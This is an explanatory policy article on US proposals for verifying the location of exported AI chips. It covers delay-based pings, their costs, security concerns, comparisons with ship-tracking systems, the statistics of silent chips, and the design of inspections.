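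As of 4 December, the final text had not appeared and neither chamber had voted on it. According to Faisal's summary, the measure would require "location tracking or inventory monitoring", so a company could probably still comply without pings. Its inclusion looked likely but not certain. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove an earlier chip measure, the Gain AI Act, from the defence package.

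### Cost and feasibility

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other industry groups asked the House committee to reconsider the "burdensome" tracking requirements. They wanted a full review of technical feasibility and standards before Congress legislated, and warned that the measures might cost too much and still fail.

The later text partly meets their request. The Commerce Department must consult industry, analyse the costs and recommend feasible methods before it writes the rules, though this review comes after the law is enacted rather than before. The first requirements must also rely on techniques that were feasible on the day of enactment. Some critics had said 180 days was unrealistic because major changes to a chip's architecture take two or three years. The amendment says it does not direct the department to require physical changes to hardware for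 location verification.

Such changes may not be necessary. James Petrie, a computing security expert at the Future of Life Institute, says Nvidia's documentation shows that its processors already contain the key the method needs. (The institute, which works on risks from AI, is a donor to Transformer's publisher.) IAPS estimated that Nvidia could introduce the system in as little as six months by updating its chips' firmware, the built-in software that controls them. The update might cost less than $1 million.

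IAPS estimates that each landmark would cost roughly $25,000 a year, so a network of 100 to 500 would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The higher figure is 0.5% of the value of the scheme that prosecutors alleged in March 2026.

These sums make it hard to call the pings themselves "burdensome". But they leave out the staff needed to follow up when chips don't respond. If the rules covered a million chips and 1% failed a check in a given month, someone would have to explain 10,000 failures, most presumably caused by broken networks, maintenance or idle machines. The sums also leave out any sales lost because customers dislike the checks, which is the cost Nvidia seems to care about most.

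Nvidia may have had fewer doubts about feasibility than its industry's public position suggested. According to a summary by Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026 that the company had privately told Foster that the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable. Even if Nvidia believed that, it could still think the requirements would be bad for business.

### Security and foreign trust

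In 2025, after the bill appeared, Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia replied that the chips contained no kill switches or backdoors, and argued that both were bad ideas for GPUs. A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely, and anyone who stole control of it could shut down a customer's data centre.

Delay-based verification doesn't require a kill switch or access to the data the chip is processing. The chip signs a number, and the landmark uses the reply to identify the chip and calculate how far away it could be. Supporters can fairly say that Nvidia's argument against kill switches does not apply to pings.

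Under Huizenga's text, nothing in the bill should be read as directing the department to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch or a location-based lock, or that meaningfully undermine its cybersecurity. This does not forbid kill switches, and the bill preserves the department's other enforcement powers. Foreign customers who worry about what Washington might demand in five years get some reassurance from this wording, but no guarantee.

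A more ordinary security concern is that new firmware can contain mistakes, and a chip that must answer outside messages gives attackers another target. Some operators isolate sensitive machines from the internet, and would have to open a channel for the landmark or use audits instead. The amendment partly accounts for this risk by requiring the later assessments to examine whether a method could introduce new vulnerabilities and what it would cost to defeat the checks on a large scale. It would be better to have those answers before the first rules, which are due a year before the assessments.

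The US government's power to keep a central record of every chip's location and current user could worry foreign customers more than the pings. The pings need to show only that a chip is within a few hundred kilometres of a landmark. The record would reveal much more about a company or a foreign government, and it would be valuable to anyone who stole it.

China's government also objects to the export controls themselves. In July 2026 it denounced the plan to add the three chip measures to the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The checks would make smuggling to China harder, so Beijing would have reason to oppose them whether or not they were secure. Its complaints are therefore weak evidence of the technical risk, though they may still influence customers elsewhere.

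The commercial objection is that buyers who distrust tracked American chips will turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. If enough of them did, the United States would lose both the sales and the ability to check where the chips are. In 2025 Huawei was still far behind in quality and scale, which limited the threat. Huizenga's text requires an annual assessment of foreign competitors and lets the Commerce Department waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on US competitiveness, among other conditions. The department must give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

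The sponsors expect the checks to increase sales. According to the July 2025 draft, better detection of smuggling would allow looser controls and larger shipments to partner countries. The amendment calls for the department to recommend such changes but does not require it to make any. A data-centre company in Malaysia could therefore accept the checks and still not get looser controls or larger shipments.

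### Chips that stay where they should

Perfect location data would not stop a Chinese company from using a chip in Malaysia over the internet. In the hearing's opening statement, Scott cited reports of Chinese developers doing this with chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips would pass every location ping, and an inspector would find them all in their racks.

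The Commerce Department dealt with this separately in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres abroad now need a US licence to supply more than 12 million points of processing performance (roughly 750 H100s on the usual measure) to companies headquartered in China. Those already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply. Enforcing the rule depends on knowing who the customers are, which a landmark server can't determine.

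## What ship tracking implies for chip location reporting

Few authors have compared chip tracking with ship tracking. *Tracking Compute Stocks and Flows*, a forum post, asks for precedents for a register of AI chips, and one commenter suggests that aircraft and ship hulls probably fit. That comparison is about registering owners, not reporting positions. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) draws instead on nuclear inspections and certification schemes for sustainable commodities. *The Chip Security Act* (2026), by GeoComply, a company that sells location checks, draws on the rules for online financial services. The comparisons with AIS and VMS below are inferences from the ship cases unless a source is named.

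### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

| Feature | AIS | VMS | Chip pings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Anyone in range | A fisheries authority | Whoever runs the landmark servers |
| Position | Stated by the ship | Stated by an approved unit | Distance limited by the speed of light |
| Identity | A number that somebody entered | A unit registered to the boat | A secret key inside the chip |
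| Movement | Normal | Normal | Rare after installation |
| Number of objects | Over 110,000 fishing vessels publicly tracked, most by AIS, plus merchant ships | About 2,100 in the Pacific system | Over 100,000 in Nvidia's software alone |
| Independent sensors | Satellites, aircraft, patrols | The same | None that can see a single chip |

VMS, which reports to a single recipient, is a closer model for chips than AIS, which broadcasts positions so that ships can avoid collisions. Nvidia's own system reports to Nvidia, which sells the chips. A chip company that has to report its own customers has a conflict of interest much like that of a flag state investigating its own fleet. To avoid such conflicts, CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) recommends that a third party run the servers instead, with certification from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department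 that enforces export controls.

The main advantage chips have over ships is the physical limit on distance. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a fast private link could make a chip appear to be somewhere else, but this would fool only a verifier who assumed ordinary internet speeds instead of the speed of light.

The key also makes a chip's identity harder to fake than an MMSI. In case a smuggler extracts the key, Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes recognising each GPU by its hardware instead, much as researchers have proposed for ships' AIS transmitters. Their method re-identified up to 100% of GPUs in small tests.

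A ship that goes silent could reappear almost anywhere within its range, but an installed chip should always be at one declared site. An authority can therefore place a landmark near that site and check only whether the chip is there. This works only if somebody keeps the list of sites up to date. CSET wants a single body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales.

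A chip that stops reporting is much harder to check remotely than a ship that does. Satellite radar could show empty water at the *Skipper*'s reported position, but a satellite image of a data centre shows only the building. The nearest equivalent to empty water is a building plainly too small to hold the chips sent there. Avellar and Grunewald point out that an inspector who finds such a mismatch has probably found a violation, even without a list of serial numbers. In most other cases, the authority has to use records or a visit to check a chip that has stopped reporting.

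### Why honest chips fall silent

**Storage** is probably the most common innocent reason for a chip to be silent. According to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026), Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion of Nvidia racks in August 2026 and roughly $3 billion more each month after that. Some of its US sites didn't have the power to run them, so the racks went to warehouses, and one team complained that it had no clear forecast for installing them. 卜 reports in *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用* that AI companies hold nearly $350 billion of assets not yet in use, but that total is too broad to show how many chips are silent.

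The proposed US checks would not cover chips inside the United States, but chips also sit in storage abroad. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to mainland China. Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, so Chinese import policy seems to have caused the delay.

**Faults and repairs** usually last hours, not weeks. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) followed a University of Illinois supercomputer with 1,168 GPUs for 855 days. The computers holding the GPUs were available 99.5% of the time. Errors rarely lasted more than a day, and one recovery took 23 hours. Avellar and Grunewald cite a replacement rate of about 0.45% a year for GPUs at the same computing centre. Even if every replacement took a month, fewer than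 0.04% of the GPUs would be missing at any moment. Less carefully run data centres may do worse.

An outage can stop every chip at a site from responding. The Illinois machine had eight system-wide outages, three caused by network problems and one by a tornado. When many ships disappear together, the usual explanation is lost reception, so the crews are not suspected. The same reasoning is riskier with chips, because a smuggler may remove an entire cluster at once. The authority could also ping ordinary computers at the site. If they don't respond either, an outage is more likely.

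A chip can also reply to a challenge and still fail the location check. *AI Compute Governance* gives a round trip of 10 milliseconds between two of Microsoft's cloud regions in South Korea. That allows a distance of 1,000 km in fibre, while China is only about 390 km from Seoul. A reply that took this long to reach a landmark in Seoul and back would not prove that a chip in South Korea was outside China. The post suggests subtracting the time for an ordinary ping to the same machine from the time for a signed reply. Congestion delays both, but relaying the challenge to a distant chip delays only the signed reply. The post acknowledges that someone cheating could slow the ordinary pings too.

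Mulligan (2025), in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, suggests that deliberate slowing would produce an unusually wide range of possible locations, which could be a red flag. The Korean example shows that the threshold for suspicion would have to be high.

**Isolated networks** permanently prevent some chips from contacting a landmark. Public figures on the number of such chips are hard to find. If owners declare these sites in advance, the chips there need not trigger alerts.

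**Scrapping** could become the largest cause if nobody records it. *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a commentary on a proposed treaty, says that AI chips typically last only a few years. With a four-year life and steady turnover, owners of 100,000 chips would retire about 480 a week. If the authority never removed them, its list would include about 25,000 dead chips after a year. Scrapping is also an obvious false excuse for a missing chip, and tankers have similarly used the IMO numbers of scrapped ships. The authority could ask owners to hand in their dead chips, or at least a sample of them.

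### What a week of silence would prove

Suppose a system covers 100,000 exported chips, of which smugglers have diverted 1%. In any given week, 90% of the diverted chips and 2% of the rest send no location reports. These figures are invented.

Of the 1,000 diverted chips, 900 are silent. Of the 99,000 honest chips, 1,980 are. The share of silent chips that smugglers have diverted is therefore

900 / (900 + 1,980) ≈ 31%

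This is a good lead but a poor basis for a penalty, because more than two silent chips in three are honest. If honest silence falls to 0.2%, only 198 honest chips are silent and the share becomes

900 / (900 + 198) ≈ 82%

If engineers improved the ping so that no diverted chip could give a valid reply, all 1,000 diverted chips would be silent. But if 2% of the chips that were not diverted still went silent, the diverted share of silent chips would rise only from 31% to about 34%. The improvement would still matter because it would expose 100 more diverted chips, but an authority whose inspectors waste most of their visits would gain much more from better records of storage and repairs.

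*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes models that treat false alarms and missed violations separately. Here the false alarm rate is 2%, and the rate of missed violations is 10%, the share of diverted chips that still answer. Debate about chip pings has concentrated on missed violations, specifically on whether a smuggler could fake a reply.

The result also depends on how common diversion is. The table keeps the 90% and varies the other two figures.

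| Chips diverted | If 10% of honest chips are silent | If 2% are | If 0.2% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 31% |
| 1% | 8% | 31% | 82% |
| 5% | 32% | 70% | 96% |

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Calculating the share of chips smuggled would also require the number exported along the same routes. That share is presumably much higher for little-known distributors in Southeast Asia than for large American cloud companies, so an authority should worry more when a distributor's chips stop reporting their location than when a cloud company's chips do.

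The share of honest owners' chips that are not reporting may be higher than 2%. If every chip spends eight weeks of a four-year life in a box, storage alone keeps nearly 4% of those chips from reporting at any moment, and more while the fleet is growing. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that the original bill did not match how companies build, deploy and move chips, and the objection is strong in the case of storage.

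Starting the checks only after installation would avoid this gap in replies, but it would also miss the stage at which shell companies ship chips to China. The EU lets fishing boats switch off their tracking units in port if they give notice and reappear in the same place, which suggests a better solution. A chip owner could declare an expected installation date and a warehouse, where inspectors could count the boxes before installation. The first valid reply would have to come from the approved site, and a missing reply would trigger an alert on the declared date.

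Smugglers can lie to get any such exemption. Suppose that owners' explanations clear nine in ten of the honest silent chips, but false explanations also clear half of the diverted ones. The authority is left with 450 diverted and 198 honest chips, so diverted chips make up 69% of those left instead of 82%, and it has wrongly cleared 450 chips. Manual VMS reports have the same weakness, and the remedy is similar. Somebody has to compare a sample of the explanations with evidence that the owner doesn't control, such as a carrier's delivery records.

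### From an alert to a visit

VMS rules set out what each party must do after a missed report, and a chip system could copy that. The timings below are illustrative.

| Step | Timing | VMS counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | After a day with no valid reply | The centre notices a missed report |
| Repeat query | During the first week, from several landmarks | The centre polls the unit |
| Owner's explanation | Within three days of a request on day 7 | The master reports manually |
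| Serial-number check | By day 14 | An inspector examines the tracking unit |
| Short-notice visit | By day 30 | The boat returns to port for checks |
| Suspension of further licences | If the owner refuses a visit or can't produce the chips | The vessel loses its authorisation to fish |

Published proposals already contain parts of this. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using pings as the first line of detection, then video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. CSET also recommends physical inspections to follow up leads. VMS rules add deadlines and a duty on the owner to answer. Chip rules modeled on them could also require an investigation after repeated failures at one site, as EU rules do for vessels.

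The repeat queries take almost no effort and should clear most chips that had only a short fault. The owner's explanation should then clear many chips at once, because innocent causes usually silence whole racks or sites. If the 1,980 silent chips in the example are in groups of 100, the authority needs only about 20 explanations.

For the serial-number check, an auditor could direct the owner's staff around the site by live video and ask to see particular chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest having staff hold up a code during the call, to guard against recorded or AI-generated video. The auditor should choose the chips at random from the authority's list. If 10% of the chips are missing, a sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them:

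1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

If only 1% are missing, the auditor needs a sample of about 300 for the same confidence.

Checking serial numbers on labels is not enough to confirm that a chip is present. A 2026 US indictment alleges that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China, and that the scheme used non-working replica servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers to deceive inspectors. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking visitors' and staff credentials against names supplied beforehand and testing whether the equipment works. A stronger check is to switch on a chip and have it sign a challenge in front of the inspector.

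Another option is to ask the owner to send specific chips to a US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. The inspector doesn't have to travel to the site, and data centres already have procedures for swapping GPUs. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective. CSET considers mail-in and video inspections less robust than pings, but that comparison matters less here because these chips have already failed to answer a ping.

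The last step is the hardest to copy, because a fishing boat needs its authorisation next season, while a shell company set up for a single purchase doesn't need another licence. The penalty would therefore have to fall on the distributor or exporter that sold it the chips. Under current US rules, chip designers and server makers are generally not liable for what happens after a resale unless they knew of the plan to divert the chips. But they must make inquiries when they see red flags, and they may not deliberately avoid finding out. If exporters received the alerts, they would find it harder to claim they had seen no red flags.

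Staffing is another constraint. Avellar and Grunewald say that the $450 million requested for BIS for 2027 would not fully close its resource gap. They propose that BIS accredit private auditors, but no such system exists yet.

### Announced and unannounced visits

The theory of inspection games supports Rehman's objection to predictable audits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) studies an inspector who must spread a fixed number of visits over a larger number of periods, while the other side can count the visits and choose when to cheat. In one version, the inspector can commit to a random schedule, and the other side then obeys the rules until the inspections run out, after which nothing deters it from cheating.

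That fits one reported route for smuggled chips. GeoComply cites a report in The Information that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek used chips that had been in data centres in other countries and were dismantled and shipped to China after passing an inspection. If the owners knew that no second inspection was coming, they knew they could safely move the chips once the first was over.

Inspection is easier for chips than for ships at sea because missing chips stay missing. A trawler may spend four hours in a closed area and leave no trace, but an inspector who visits at any later time can find an empty rack, unless the owner has filled it with replicas. Even an annual visit on a fixed date is therefore useful, although an owner who ships the chips out the day after a visit has a year before anyone looks again.

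Suppose that the authority instead gives each site a 1-in-12 chance of a visit every month. It makes the same number of visits on average, but the chance of at least one within six months of the diversion is

1 − (11/12)⁶ ≈ 41%

compared with zero under the fixed schedule. The drawback is that about 35% of sites would go a whole year without a visit. Combining a scheduled annual audit with occasional surprise visits deals with both problems, and nuclear inspectors also use both kinds, as Rehman notes. A day or two of notice may be unavoidable if inspectors need access to a secure building. It is much less useful to a smuggler than several weeks, which might be enough to bring the chips back or build replicas.

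### Chips that nobody enrolled

A chip that was never in the system can't trigger an alert. It is like a vessel that never carried AIS, except that radar surveys can't count chips the way they count ships. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that existing chips lack sophisticated location mechanisms and urges governments to start tracking them closely by other means.

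Manufacturing records could at least show how many chips are unaccounted for. Cankaya, in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, says that all modern processors receive unique identifiers in the factory. He asks the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make a cryptographic commitment to its list of these identifiers, which would make later changes detectable without revealing the contents. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) proposes that companies notify BIS of exports, re-exports and changes of owner. Comparing TSMC's list with a register built from these notifications would reveal which chips left the factory and were never registered, but not where they were.

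Nuclear inspectors learned the danger of checking only what an owner declares. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the International Atomic Energy Agency's early inspections focused on individual facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. The agency later began using a much wider range of information about each country. A chip authority could make the same mistake if it looked only at chips on its own list that were not reporting their location.

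### Confidentiality and rival states

Confidentiality matters more for a register of owners and sites than for the pings. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, points out that chip operators already track much more than a ping would show, including each GPU's power consumption and temperature. If the register is as secret as VMS data, outsiders will find it just as hard to judge how the authority handles its cases. The authority could instead publish how many alerts it raised, how many the owners explained, and how many chips the inspectors failed to find.

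Avellar and Grunewald hope that tools tested on exports could later help to monitor international agreements on AI. The first steps might also work between rival states, but the last would not. The United States can threaten to withhold the next shipment from a Malaysian distributor, but it has no such leverage over a country that makes its own chips, and its inspectors can enter only with that country's consent. Verification could also be much harder in sensitive military facilities, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends against putting AI data centres there.

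Many chips that had not been diverted could also go silent suddenly, as legitimate ships did in the Strait of Hormuz. A government might order its data centres to block foreign pings because it feared espionage or attack. If that silenced 80% of the undiverted chips in the example, the probability that a silent chip had been diverted would be barely above the original 1%. The authority would have about 80,000 alerts and would need inspectors to investigate them, but the same government could refuse to let the inspectors in.
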